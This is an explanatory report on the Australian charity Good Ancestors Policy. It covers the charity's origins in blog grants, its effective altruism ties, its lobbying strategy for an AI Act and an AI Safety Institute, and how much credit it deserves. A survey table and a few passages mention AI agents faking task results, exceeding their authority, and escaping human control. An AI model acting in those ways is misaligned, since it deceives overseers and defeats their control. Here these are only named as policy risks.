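# Good Ancestors Policy: strategy, funding and ties to Australian effective altruism

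## What is Good Ancestors, and how is it tied to effective altruism?

Good Ancestors is a small Australian charity that lobbies governments to prepare for catastrophes, especially those that advanced AI might cause. Its registered name is Good Ancestors Policy Ltd, which older documents shorten to GAP. In a 2025 funding application, the charity described its purpose as advocating for Australian policies that address global catastrophic risks, including pandemics and AI, and estimated that about 80% of its effort went to AI safety. Its chief executive, Greg Sadler, took the job after a long career in the Australian public service.

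A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does very great harm across a country or the world, such as an engineered pandemic. The term "existential risk" is narrower and covers only human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic, but most writers on the subject would not call it existential because the survivors could rebuild. People who worry about advanced AI tend to have both kinds of risk in mind, since an AI system might help somebody make a weapon or might itself permanently escape human control.

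Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Australia is wealthy and 60% of its people donate, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Australia*, but most of the money stays in the country and only a small fraction reaches the world's most effective charities. EA's best-known argument is that more of it should go abroad, for instance to buy insecticide-treated bed nets.

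Getting from funding bed nets to lobbying about AI takes two further premises. The first is that future people matter too, and that there may be a great many of them. Effective altruists call a strong version of this view longtermism, under which even a small reduction in the chance of extinction is worth a lot. The second is that governments hold most of the means of prevention. Many effective altruists support funding bed nets but doubt these further premises. Good Ancestors takes its name from the longtermist idea that a good ancestor acts well towards people who do not exist yet.

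The charity started small. In 2023 it had one full-time-equivalent employee and six volunteers, with revenue of AUD 695,000 and spending of AUD 146,000, according to CivicGraph's *Good Ancestors Policy Ltd* (2026), a copy of data from the national charity register. By the time of the 2025 application, Sadler's team included Nathan Sherburn, Luke Freeman and Emily Grundy. Recent grants had paid to recruit Freeman and Grundy.

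### From a blog's grant to a charity

The earliest money came from the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author, Scott Alexander, has many effective altruists among his readers. In December 2021 he announced a round of grants chosen from 656 applications. One recipient, listed in *ACX Grants Results* only as "NA", was an experienced Australian political operative who commented on the blog as AshLael. The grant paid for a year of his time. He proposed to lobby for effective altruist causes himself or to train others in how political change happens, and Alexander admitted to having "no idea what to do with him right now".

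NA was Nathan Ashby. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates* reported that by November 2022 he had founded the Institute for Effective Policy with Austen Erickson and Susan Pennings. The three were seeking an amendment to the bill for a national disaster fund so that the fund could pay for work on longer-term risks, and were trying to build a broader and more unified EA policy community in Australia. The government had also invited them to a national summit on resilience. Alexander listed this work under biosecurity and existential safety, without mentioning AI.

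Sadler first appears in the blog's account in February 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024) reports that Ashby had recommended "his colleague Greg Sadler at Good Ancestors" to carry on the work, so Alexander made the next grant to Sadler. In June 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, which by then listed the work under AI advocacy, described Good Ancestors as the same lobbying organisation that the grants programme had founded in its first year, "after a change in name and leadership".

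The dates do not fit a simple change of name. *What's Happening in Australia*, a directory that local effective altruists compiled in late 2022, invited readers to an office-warming party on 10 November of that year and already listed Sadler as leading the Good Ancestors Project's policy work. So Sadler was running a separate policy effort under the Good Ancestors name in the same few weeks that Alexander was reporting on Ashby's institute. The directory does not mention the Institute for Effective Policy, Ashby, Erickson or Pennings. It lists Nathan Sherburn and Bradley Tjandra as the founders of the Good Ancestors Project.

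A handover fits these facts better than a renaming. Two groups in a small community lobbied on overlapping subjects, their leaders worked together closely enough for Ashby to call Sadler a colleague, and Sadler's group inherited the work and the funder. Alexander seems to have reached a similar view, since Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says that Ashby's work "eventually evolved (it's complicated)" into the present charity. It remains unclear when and on what terms the two efforts joined, and what became of Erickson and Pennings. Some of the early successes that funders credit to Good Ancestors may therefore belong to Ashby's institute. Alexander's phrase about having founded it is a funder's view, which traces the organisation's history through its funding.

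### Two companies with nearly the same name

According to *What's Happening in Australia*, the Good Ancestors Project of 2022 had three arms, which is a second source of confusion. Tjandra, a former actuary, managed a shared office in Sydney for people doing EA or longtermist work. Sherburn and Tjandra ran an operations service that offered fiscal sponsorship, meaning it would employ people and hold grant money for projects that had no legal entity of their own. Sadler ran policy. A fundraising page at Giving What We Can gives the Project's mission as finding project ideas that could benefit future generations, connecting talented people to them and providing support. The page was for a sale of the Project's surplus office furniture, with the proceeds going to three longtermist funds.

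Good Ancestors Policy Ltd and The Good Ancestors Project Ltd are separate legal entities. CivicGraph's copies of the register, dated June 2026, list them under different business numbers, though both have their address in Parkdale, a suburb of Melbourne. In 2023, the Project received AUD 1.3 million, almost all of it donations, and spent nearly the same amount, according to CivicGraph's *The Good Ancestors Project Ltd* (2026), which lists its beneficiaries as "other charities". This is consistent with a fiscal sponsor, which passes on money it receives for other groups. The policy company, by contrast, kept most of its income that year.

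In 2022 the Project's organisers used the Good Ancestors web address. The register data now list that address for the policy company, and CivicGraph lists the Wollemi Foundation's website for the Project. The most likely explanation is that the policy arm grew into its own company and took the Good Ancestors name, while the Project kept the back-office business and adopted another name. The companies' business numbers slightly support this. An Australian company's business number normally ends in its company number, and the regulator issues company numbers roughly in order. The Project's company number is lower, which suggests that it was registered first.

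The register data do not prove that story, because they do not show whether one company set up or ever controlled the other, or whether any contract binds them now. CivicGraph counts two directors on each board who also sit on other boards, and it names Freeman as one of the Project's. Two people serving on both boards would explain those counts, but so would other arrangements. Even funders have mixed the companies up. The 2024 grant page at Manifund, the platform that handled Alexander's payments, lists Sadler at "Good Ancestors Project", while Alexander's own post uses only "Good Ancestors". A claim about "Good Ancestors" from before 2025 may therefore refer to either company.

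### People in common

Good Ancestors is not a branch of an effective altruist organisation. The movement's national charity, Effective Altruism Australia, is a separate body. It says it mainly raises money for global health and climate charities, and that its community team supports local groups and the regional conference, EAGxAustralasia. In a submission to a government inquiry, it put its grants since 2017 at almost AUD 20 million. A newer sister charity, Effective Altruism Australia: Environment, handles the climate work.

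Sadler connects them. He was already Secretary of Effective Altruism Australia when he led the Good Ancestors policy arm in 2022, and he helped to found the environmental charity. In 2025 Good Ancestors still had him on the board or advisory board of Effective Altruism Australia. The same list included three other organisations:

- ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a disaster such as nuclear war, and which benefited from the same 2021 round of blog grants as Ashby;
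- Global Shield, which lobbies governments on global catastrophic risk;
- Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor for AI safety projects.

The list does not separate board seats from advisory ones, which matters because directors, unlike advisers, share legal responsibility for a charity. It also dates from 2025, so it is not good evidence of who holds these roles in late 2026.

Sadler's other credentials are unrelated to effective altruism. The charity says he held senior positions on catastrophic risk, the COVID-19 response, cyber security and critical infrastructure protection during 15 years of public service. He also worked on counter-terrorism, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and served as a senior political adviser. This background is more typical of a lobbyist than of someone at an EA organisation.

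The rest of the team more clearly comes from within the effective altruism movement. Freeman led Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, from 2020 to 2024. During that time, he and Michael Townsend, a researcher on his staff, sat on the board of the Good Ancestors Project. Grundy was research lead at Ready Research, a behavioural science group co-founded by Michael Noetel, who chaired Effective Altruism Australia at the time. She later worked on AI governance at MIT. Sherburn co-founded a start-up and began a doctorate in educational software before he and Tjandra set up the Project.

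Praise for Good Ancestors from within the effective altruism movement often comes from people who know its staff, so it deserves less weight. For example, one donor who was making a modest grant to the charity through Manifund disclosed that Chelsea Liang, a former Good Ancestors employee, was a friend and colleague, and that Sadler had once advised on the donor's own vaccine project. The donor asked Liang about the charity's work before deciding, and gave the money despite thinking it reasonably likely that the charity would close. There is nothing improper in this, and the donor was open about it.

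### Joint work and shared ideas

Good Ancestors has had several joint projects with EA groups. These are stronger evidence of ties than shared directors, because both organisations must agree to a joint project. Shared directors suggest that people in the two organisations know each other, and perhaps that one organisation influences the other.

One concerned the rules for charities. The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, held an inquiry into philanthropy as part of a plan to double giving by 2030. Good Ancestors' *Productivity Commission Inquiry into Philanthropy* says that the charity wrote a submission with Effective Altruism Australia. The Commission published a submission whose opening describes it as the joint work of Effective Altruism Australia and its environmental sister organisation. If this is the same submission, Good Ancestors helped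 draft it but did not sign it. Either way, Sadler had a role in both Good Ancestors and Effective Altruism Australia, as an officer of one and chief executive of the other.

Good Ancestors and the Australian EA AI Governance group also prepared a joint submission to a government consultation on how to reduce the risks of AI, and held an event for community members who wanted to write their own. The announcement, *Have your say on the Australian Government’s AI Policy*, stated that the organisers would assume attendees already knew the worst risks and would focus on what the government could do. The organisers also promised advice and feedback on drafts. For information on the risks, the announcement referred readers to 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation. Such an event would help existing supporters take part in the consultation but would do little to persuade newcomers.

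Sadler also spoke on a keynote panel at the movement's 2023 Australian conference, beside speakers from animal welfare and arms control. His biography for EAGxAustralia's *Effective policy in Australia* says that at Good Ancestors he works to translate EA ideas and research into policy. The speaking slot is a weak tie because outsiders get them too, but the biography directly acknowledges that his work draws on EA.

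The most substantial partnership was a training programme over the southern summer of 2024–25 with the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit that prepares people for work in AI safety. Good Ancestors' *AI Governance Summer Fellowship* names seven fellows and a research manager, Gareth Kindler, who guided two groups as each wrote a paper. One group argued that Pacific Island nations, though vulnerable to AI risks, could shape global rules by voting as a bloc in the United Nations, much as they had gained influence on climate change. The other called for Australia to set up its own AI Safety and Security Institute to coordinate research, advise the government on policy and deal with AI risks to national security. It suggested that the government might later expand the institute to serve the region. Both papers carry a notice that they do not necessarily represent the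 policy of either sponsor. The Pacific argument came up again in October 2025, when Alexander renewed his support partly because he considered Australia a good base for building influence among island states, which each have a UN vote.

The charity has changed how it describes its ideas. In 2022 the policy arm said that it developed "Australian-specific policies derived from effective altruist, longtermist and related principles". The 2025 application keeps "Australian-specific policies" but now aims them at "this century's most challenging problems", without mentioning the principles. A lobbyist who deals with ministers of all political views has good reason to describe the problem and leave out the philosophy. Concealment is an unlikely explanation, since Good Ancestors was applying to funders who know the movement well and named Effective Altruism Australia in the same document. Alexander,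 who does not have to deal with ministers, wrote in 2025 that the charity brings "the x-risk/alignment perspective" into Australian policy. X-risk means existential risk, and alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

### Its neighbours

The late-2022 directory is the best single overview of the community Good Ancestors came from, though the groups wrote their own entries, and Townsend, a board member of the Project, suggested the directory and reviewed all of it. The table lists the groups closest to Good Ancestors in their work or premises.

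| Group | What it did in late 2022 | Overlap with Good Ancestors |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Support | Coaching, events and fiscal sponsorship for early-career alignment researchers | Used the Project's Sydney office |
| AI Safety Australia & New Zealand | A fellowship, a retreat and discussion groups for aspiring researchers | None in the directory |
| Foundations for Tomorrow | Research and political outreach on behalf of future generations | None in the directory; a similar aim |
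| Ready Research | Behavioural science on giving, diet and institutional decisions | Grundy later joined Good Ancestors |
| Sentience Institute | Research on the moral standing of animals and digital minds | Used the Project's Sydney office |
| Lead Exposure Elimination Project | Campaigns for the regulation of lead paint | Used the Project's Sydney office |

The two AI safety groups in the table trained and supported researchers but didn't lobby. Foundations for Tomorrow courted politicians and invited readers to take part in a Parliamentary Friendship Group for Future Generations, but its subject was future generations in general. That left room for an organisation that would take AI safety to ministers and officials, a role Good Ancestors has since filled. It also coordinates Australians for AI Safety, a public campaign. Along with two other Australian organisations, Gradient Institute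 and Harmony Intelligence, it contributed to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI backed by many governments. Alexander, who was funding part of its work at the time, called it "one of Australia's most influential AI safety organizations" in 2025, though Australia has few such organisations.

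## How does Good Ancestors expect to reduce catastrophic risk?

Good Ancestors expects to reduce catastrophic risk by persuading the Australian government to adopt particular policies, mostly about AI. Its 2025 funding application sets out its theory of change, that is, the steps by which it expects its work to produce the result it wants.

### From an opportunity to a minister's office

Good Ancestors begins by choosing a subject. It told funders that it looks for an opportunity for significant impact, a policy window and an angle of its own. A policy window is a period when a particular policy change is possible, such as during an election or a government review. The charity needs all three because it gains nothing from pursuing an important reform that no minister will support, or from joining an active debate to which it has nothing to add. However, the changes that a small charity can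 most easily win are often ones the government was already inclined to make. Its counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without its work, may therefore be smallest where it appears most successful.

Staff then review existing research and proposals and adapt them to Australia. This helps only if officials are willing to act but lack a usable proposal. In the year before the application, the charity also began doing its own research, partly to gain credibility. One project, with UK government funding, examined new AI risks. Another, with an Australian university, compared global catastrophic risks with traditional hazards.

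Once it has a proposal, the charity builds pressure for it through the media, the public and allied organisations, which it calls the "outside game". By 2025 its allies included church groups, unions, animal advocates and youth advocates. They don't have to accept longtermism, as long as they ask for the same policies. A union, for example, might support the same AI rules to protect jobs. But a broad coalition could shift the proposal towards its members' own concerns and away from catastrophes.

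The inside game is direct work with ministers, advisers and officials. Good Ancestors reported roughly ten times as many meetings with elected officials as before, though it gave neither number. It also reported "echoes", meaning that officials said they had come across similar ideas elsewhere. The outside game helps in this way only if officials take a proposal more seriously when several groups bring it to them. That is plausible, but Good Ancestors coordinates some of those groups itself, so the similar ideas officials hear may have come from Good Ancestors.

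The application's explanation mostly ends at policy change. For a new policy to make anyone safer, the government must give it money, staff and powers, and it must then either change the behaviour of AI companies, most of which are overseas, or limit the damage when something goes wrong.

### The demands

About 80% of Good Ancestors' effort goes to AI, where its two main demands are an Australian AI Act and an Australian AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that would test advanced AI and advise on its risks. *Horizon 2* (2025), the charity's submission on the national cyber security strategy, asks for a technical body without regulatory powers.

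The Act would supply the powers, in the form of mandatory guardrails: legally binding safety duties for high-risk AI. The government had itself proposed ten guardrails in 2024. According to the science news service Scimex, it was considering whether to fit them into existing laws, pass framework legislation to adapt those laws, or write a new law for the whole economy. Good Ancestors wants a dedicated Act with the following features:

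- developers would have to publish a safety framework, and a scorecard for each model covering such things as its capacity for cyber attacks;
- a regulator or minister could make recognised international standards compulsory;
- open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would need sturdier safeguards than closed ones, because nobody can recall them after release.

An institute without an Act can warn the public about a dangerous model but cannot stop its release, which is roughly Australia's position in late 2026. The government has set up the institute (Weatherall, 2026, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*), but its National AI Plan avoided the mandatory rules, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has since proposed new safety mandates, and The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026) collected academic comment on them.

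Pandemic prevention takes up much of the remaining effort. The charity says it has coordinated public health leaders in calling for safer laboratories, action on engineered pandemics and research into cleaner indoor air. It made its most concrete proposal in a submission to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry (Good Ancestors, 2023). Companies make synthetic DNA to order, and Australia already requires permits to import it. The charity wanted those permits to require foreign suppliers to screen every order for dangerous sequences. Someone who used AI to design a pathogen would still have to obtain the DNA, so screening would be useful even if the AI's safeguards failed. The requirement would not cover DNA made in Australia.

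### A change of emphasis

In that 2023 submission, Good Ancestors described itself as "dedicated to reducing existential risk and improving the long-term future of humanity". By August 2025 it had dropped existential risk from the description but still mentioned the long-term future.

Good Ancestors' arguments also moved from catastrophic risk towards economic opportunity. In 2023 the charity devoted several pages to rogue AI, including ChaosGPT, a program that an anonymous user had told to destroy humanity but that got no further than posting on Twitter. It cited a survey in which 48% of AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and it warned against a "gold rush" attitude to AI. Its account of that year's submission to the federal government, *Safe and Responsible AI*, expressed concern that ministers might be ignoring existential and catastrophic risks in pursuit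 of economic benefit. Its pitch to the Treasury in January 2025 carried the heading "AI as an Economic Opportunity".

The charity's demands also became milder. It had wanted New South Wales to keep out new frontier (most advanced) models unless their developers could use research into the models' inner workings to show that unpredictable behaviour was highly unlikely. No developer could have shown that in 2023. The Act it proposed in 2025 starts with documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish voluntarily.

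Some of this is a matter of audience, as it was when the charity dropped effective altruist language. The older worries still appear further down in the 2025 cyber submission, which has a section on AI systems escaping human control and recommends a global agreement that would include ceilings on AI capability. The economic argument wasn't new either. In 2023 the charity helped publicise an open letter telling the industry minister that AI would deliver its economic potential only if it was ethical. The charity seems to have changed its presentation more than its beliefs. But a government that accepts the economic case may build an institute to reassure consumers rather than to look for catastrophic capabilities.

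### The campaign for an Australian AISI

The campaign for an Australian AISI went through every step of the theory. The opportunity came from the Seoul Declaration, an international statement on AI safety that Australia signed in May 2024. Good Ancestors read it as a commitment to create an institute, and pointed out in 2025 that Australia was the only signatory without one. This let the charity ask ministers to keep a promise, which is easier than persuading them to adopt a new idea.

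An institute was also easier to win than an Act. In *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, which Open Forum republished from a national security publication, Sadler conceded that an Act "might face a rocky political path". A trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta had complained to the Trump administration about Australia's planned rules for high-risk AI, and they would have less to object to in an institute that only tests and advises.

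The policy window was the federal election of May 2025. When Good Ancestors announced the campaign to effective altruists, it cited forecasts of about a 40% chance that no party would win a majority, a result that would have let small parties and independents bargain for policies. The charity's angle was its chief executive's knowledge of the public service and its network of experts willing to sign letters.

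Good Ancestors had adapted the proposal for the Treasury that January, asking for $8–50 million a year, presumably in Australian dollars, in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26*. The charity argued that AI would be a major economic force, that Australia could export AI testing and assurance, that the public needed a reason to trust AI, that government needed its own technical staff, and that Australia had made international commitments. The economic case depends mostly on trust. The charity reported that 69% of Australians were worried about AI safety, the highest share in any country, and argued that this worry was slowing adoption.

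Good Ancestors calculated that the institute's proposed budget was between 0.001% and 0.1% of the yearly benefits of faster AI adoption by 2030. This comparison overstates the case for the institute because it divides the institute's cost by the whole value of AI to Australia, which the charity put at $45–600 billion a year. Australia would get most of that value without an institute.

The gap between slow and fast adoption is a fairer measure. The Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, estimated that generative AI would add AUD 45 billion a year by 2030 if adoption was slow and AUD 115 billion if it was fast. Good Ancestors has described fast adoption as worth 156% more or 2.6 times as much, and slow adoption as worth 61% less. These figures all match the Tech Council's estimate, so they should not count as separate evidence. The gap is AUD 70 billion, and an institute costing AUD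 50 million would pay for itself by closing less than 0.1% of it. But the estimate concerns the speed of adoption, whatever the cause, and is not evidence that a testing institute would make people trust AI more.

Australians for AI Safety ran the public campaign. In 2023 Good Ancestors said it volunteered its support to this group, with Sadler as a spokesperson, and by 2025 it was coordinating the group. The campaign's open letter asked the next government for an AI safety institute and an AI Act. Its organisers called it expert-led and especially wanted experts and public figures to sign, but anyone could.

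The campaign also asked candidates and parties for their positions and published the results on 30 April, three days before the vote, in Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party and Trumpet of Patriots backed both policies, as did Senator David Pocock and other independents. The Libertarian Party was generally opposed. The conservative Coalition accused the Labor government of inaction but took no position, and the scorecard gave Labor a question mark as well. Neither side that could form a government had committed itself, and Labor then won a large majority, so the supportive independents had little bargaining power in the lower house.

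On 14 May, Tim Ayres's first day as industry minister, the campaign sent the letter to him and to Andrew Charlton, the new assistant minister for technology. The announcement, Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025), presented safety as a way to achieve the government's own productivity goals and claimed that tens of thousands of Australians had used the scorecard. For detail, it referred ministers to Good Ancestors' *Australian AI Policy White Paper*, which added proposals to host the next international AI summit, recruit Australian experts working overseas and strengthen the voluntary safety standard. Among its longer-term plans, the charity again suggested a treaty to cap AI capability. What was said in private meetings is mostly unknown, since the charity says it cannot share all its evidence publicly.

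### The survey of 64 experts

In August 2025 Good Ancestors published its AI Legislation Stress Test, a survey that Sadler and Freeman wrote up to show where Australian law falls short. It covered 64 people with expertise in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security or law. They rated five threats on whether current government measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years, and how bad the harm would be. The charity gave these results in its cyber security submission:

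| Threat | Measures inadequate | Harm likely within five years | High impact if it occurs | Catastrophic if it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents that bungle a task or fake the results | 78% | 71% | 48% | Not given |
| AI agents that exceed their authority | 80% | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 86% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities, such as weapons knowledge | 84% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
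| Loss of human control over an AI system | 93% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

"Likely" meant a chance of at least 55%. Moderate harm started at nine deaths or AUD 20 million in costs, high impact at 41 deaths or AUD 200 million, and catastrophe above 1,000 deaths or AUD 20 billion.

The charity's threshold for moderate harm is low for a whole country, so experts who expect AI agents to do AUD 20 million of damage in five years are not predicting a catastrophe. By comparison, an ordinary accident, a faulty software update from the security firm CrowdStrike, cost Australia more than AUD 1 billion in July 2024, according to *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a paper on how well societies can withstand AI risks. That loss would count as high impact on the charity's scale.

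Good Ancestors nevertheless concluded that "expert consensus confirms these threats are likely, severe", though its own results were more mixed. Most of the experts thought harm likely for only two of the five threats, and only open-weight misuse had a majority for both likelihood and high impact. They thought loss of control was the most dangerous threat but the least likely. There was a consensus that current measures are inadequate.

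Sadler made a good argument on that point in Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). Australia has regulators for AI in medical devices and in aircraft, but nobody is responsible for the risks of general-purpose models. The experts' top policy priority was access to dangerous capabilities, a risk that starts with the developer and that an Australian business using the model can do little about. The timing also suited the charity's strategy, because the Productivity Commission had just recommended a pause on mandatory guardrails and Labor was divided over them.

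It is hard to judge how far the result would hold among other experts. Neither the submission nor the press release explains how the charity chose the 64 experts, and some already had ties to it. Justin Olive worked at Arcadia Impact, the charity's partner in the training programme, and Alexander Saeri had spoken in support of the election scorecard. People who agree to assess AI threats for an AI safety charity probably worry about them more than most. Experts who find current measures inadequate also don't necessarily support an AI Act.

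### Does Australian policy matter to global risk?

Even if Good Ancestors wins everything it asks for, the effect on global risk is open to doubt, because Australia does not build frontier models and its institutions depend heavily on foreign technology. The donor who made a modest grant through Manifund wrote that another supporter, Joel, had this reservation, and the donor slightly shared it.

Scott Alexander made the case for Australia in Astral Codex Ten's 2025 grants update. He argued that middle-sized countries have some power in international standards bodies, and that companies will usually obey any rule that is not too burdensome in a country with a significant market. He also argued that a national AI safety institute would considerably enlarge a field that is small by the standards of government programmes.

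The argument about companies is weaker than it looks. Facebook blocked news in Australia for eight days in 2021, during a dispute over a law to make platforms pay publishers, and restored it after the government agreed to amendments. An AI developer could also withhold a model until it got better terms. Publishing a safety framework costs so little that most developers would comply, but the leading ones already do it, so the law would mainly affect the rest. An Australian law could also do little about an open-weight model released in another country, or an AI system that escaped control in a foreign laboratory before it was offered for sale in Australia.

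Other countries might copy Australia's AI rules. Liang, the former Good Ancestors employee, told the Manifund donor that plain tobacco packaging began in Australia and spread to more than 20 countries. The precedent is real, but the comparison is generous, because any country can change the cigarette packets in its own shops, while rules on frontier AI matter most in the few countries that develop it. Sadler himself presented an Australian AI Act as a way to align with the European Union, which would mean Australia was following the EU's example.

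Both Alexander and the charity's fellows also hoped to win the votes of Pacific Island states at the United Nations. Those votes could help put AI safety on the agenda. But General Assembly resolutions do not generally bind governments, and a treaty that limited AI capability would achieve little without the United States and China.

The argument about enlarging the field is better, because test results and trained researchers are useful wherever the models come from. It depends on the institute's size and mandate. In late 2025, after the government had decided to create the institute, Good Ancestors surveyed 139 professionals in AI safety and policy. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported that more than half would refuse to work there if its budget were less than $10 million a year. The lowest budget the charity had requested was below that. About 31% wanted the institute to concentrate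 on catastrophic risks, and 58% wanted it to cover everyday harms too. Some respondents valued Australia's independence from the United States and China, and one hoped Australia could convene talks that neither superpower could.

Several of the charity's proposals don't depend on influencing other countries. Australia can screen the DNA it imports, and it can write a crisis plan for AI incidents, as the charity urged in its cyber security submission. Neither would prevent a disaster that began overseas, but the crisis plan could reduce the harm once it reached Australia.

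## Has its advocacy changed Australian policy?

Australia now has an AI Safety Institute, and in November 2026 the Prime Minister promised binding rules for the companies that build the most advanced AI. Good Ancestors had asked for both, but it is hard to show that it caused either, because many other people were also asking and a security breach changed the politics of AI rules.

The table sorts the claims Good Ancestors made in its 2025 funding application by whether they describe what it did, who listened to it, or what the government then decided. Only the government's decisions can show counterfactual impact.

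| Kind of evidence | What Good Ancestors claims |
|---|---|
| Activity | Testimony to the Senate, media appearances, regular articles in a national security publication, and about ten times as many meetings with elected officials as before |
| Access | Government use of its briefs in internal decisions, briefings for Australian delegates to international forums, and citations by government, think tanks and industry groups |
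| Changed decisions | A new rule for a government fund, and specific recommendations in government reviews, including one on tax-deductible donations |

The rise in meetings is weak evidence of influence on policy, since an increase from two to twenty would account for it. Government use of the briefs would be better evidence, but Good Ancestors keeps some of its evidence private, so outsiders can check only a few of its claims. Such privacy is normal in lobbying, because ministers' offices don't want their private conversations described in funding applications.

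### The Senate testimony

In 2025 the charity told readers of Astral Codex Ten that a grant from the blog had helped it testify to the Senate's AI inquiry alongside Google, Microsoft and Facebook. It said it was "the only nonprofit to give oral evidence to the inquiry".

That claim is wrong. The Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists witnesses from six days of hearings, and Sadler appeared on the fifth, 16 August 2024. The committee had already heard from Digital Rights Watch, Human Rights Watch, the Human Rights Law Centre, the think tank Per Capita, Gradient Institute and several unions. The claim would be true of 16 August alone, when the other witnesses from outside government were Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the start-up Harmony Intelligence. That may explain the mistake. Facebook's owner, Meta, testified on 11 September.

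The part of the committee's report on frontier AI and catastrophic risk is only four paragraphs long, and two of them cite the charity's submission. Both citations are for its description of the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 international statement in which Australia and other countries recognised that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. The committee could have taken this from the declaration itself, which it also cites. Still, the submission may have helped to get the subject into a report that is mostly about copyright, jobs, automated decisions and energy use.

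The committee's recommendations were also close to what Good Ancestors wanted. They called for a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy, with general-purpose models explicitly included in its list of high-risk uses. But the dedicated law was an option from the government's own proposals paper, and the two Coalition senators dissented from the report. None of the three recommendations in the chapter on regulation asked for an Australian AISI, which, according to Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, was the main subject of the charity's submission.

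### The fund

Good Ancestors says it persuaded the government to change the rules of a fund "so that grants can tackle global catastrophic risks". It does not name the fund, but the most likely candidate is the Disaster Ready Fund, which began in July 2023. In late 2022, Ashby's Institute for Effective Policy was seeking to amend a national disaster fund bill for much the same purpose.

The fund's public description gives the claim little support. The National Emergency Management Agency, which runs the fund, says in *Disaster Ready Fund* that the fund exists to help communities "mitigate the impacts of natural hazards" and build resilience before disasters occur. That seems to exclude engineered pandemics and AI. But only one of the fund's three objectives mentions natural hazards. The other two refer to disasters in general, so the legal rules may be broader than the summary.

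The first round gave AUD 200 million to 185 projects, including levees, flood warning systems and a sea wall. A project closer to the charity's concerns, a plan for meeting community needs during "catastrophic disasters" in the Australian Capital Territory, received AUD 291,000. Nothing in the project's description suggests that it depended on a special rule.

If Good Ancestors could document the change, it would be strong evidence of counterfactual impact. Few organisations would think to lobby for such a technical amendment, so the government would probably not have made it unprompted. Ashby's institute might deserve some of the credit, though, and the change would have reduced risk only if somebody had since won a grant because of it.

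### How Australia got its AI Safety Institute

The institute is the charity's best-known success. Australia signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024, and Good Ancestors spent the next 18 months reminding the government of it. At the August hearing, Senator David Pocock said of the money Canada and the UK spend on their institutes, "That seems very doable to me". The quotation comes from the campaign's own press release, Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* (2024), which also reports his worry that Ed Husic, then industry minister, was setting up temporary expert groups instead of a permanent institute.

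Good Ancestors repeated its request for an institute in its submission on the government's cyber security bills that October (*Cyber Security Legislative Package*), and again in its budget submission and election campaign. The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. Sadler said in Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) that it "wouldn't have happened without sustained effort" from hundreds of experts, researchers and members of the public.

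There are several other possible explanations. Australia was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, and it was awkward to belong without having an institute. Microsoft had also argued for one, and its witness, Lee Hickin, told the Senate hearing about the value of joining other countries' institutes. His evidence began about 27 minutes before Sadler's, according to the time stamps in the campaign's press release. By the time of the announcement, the Business Council of Australia, the Tech Policy Design Institute and Electronic Frontiers Australia had also called for an institute. A government is likely to pay more attention to Microsoft and the country's main business lobby than to a small charity.

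Polls also showed public concern about AI safety. In a University of Queensland survey from November 2025, 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI was safe, and 90% said they would trust AI more if Australia had an AISI. But Noetel, the former chair of Effective Altruism Australia, led the survey, and its results came out in the month of the decision, probably too late to affect it. A more independent Lowy Institute poll, which the campaign cited in 2024, found that more than half of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

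The government may also have offered the institute as a substitute for mandatory guardrails, the charity's other main demand. It announced the institute a week before publishing the National AI Plan, which left the guardrails out.

Good Ancestors probably made some difference. The government went a year and a half after Seoul without creating an institute, and the minister changed in that time, so the idea could easily have been dropped. The charity coordinated the public campaign and had already worked out what an institute might do. The charity's work seems more likely to have brought the decision forward than to have been the only reason for it.

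### What the institute became

The government gave the Australian AISI AUD 29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and AUD 7.9 million a year from 2029–30, according to its response to the Senate inquiry, tabled on 1 April (Australian Government, 2026). Funding over the first four years averages about AUD 7.5 million a year, slightly below the smallest budget the charity appears to have requested. Most of the professionals the charity surveyed would not agree to work at an institute with a budget that low. The UK institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to Australians for AI Safety.

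The government assigned the institute to monitor and test frontier models, share what it learns with ministers and regulators, and work with its counterparts overseas. In its Senate submission, Good Ancestors had proposed much the same role for an institute, which would evaluate advanced systems, drive safety research and partner with other institutes. Both plans follow the model of the UK institute, so the resemblance does not prove that Good Ancestors influenced the government.

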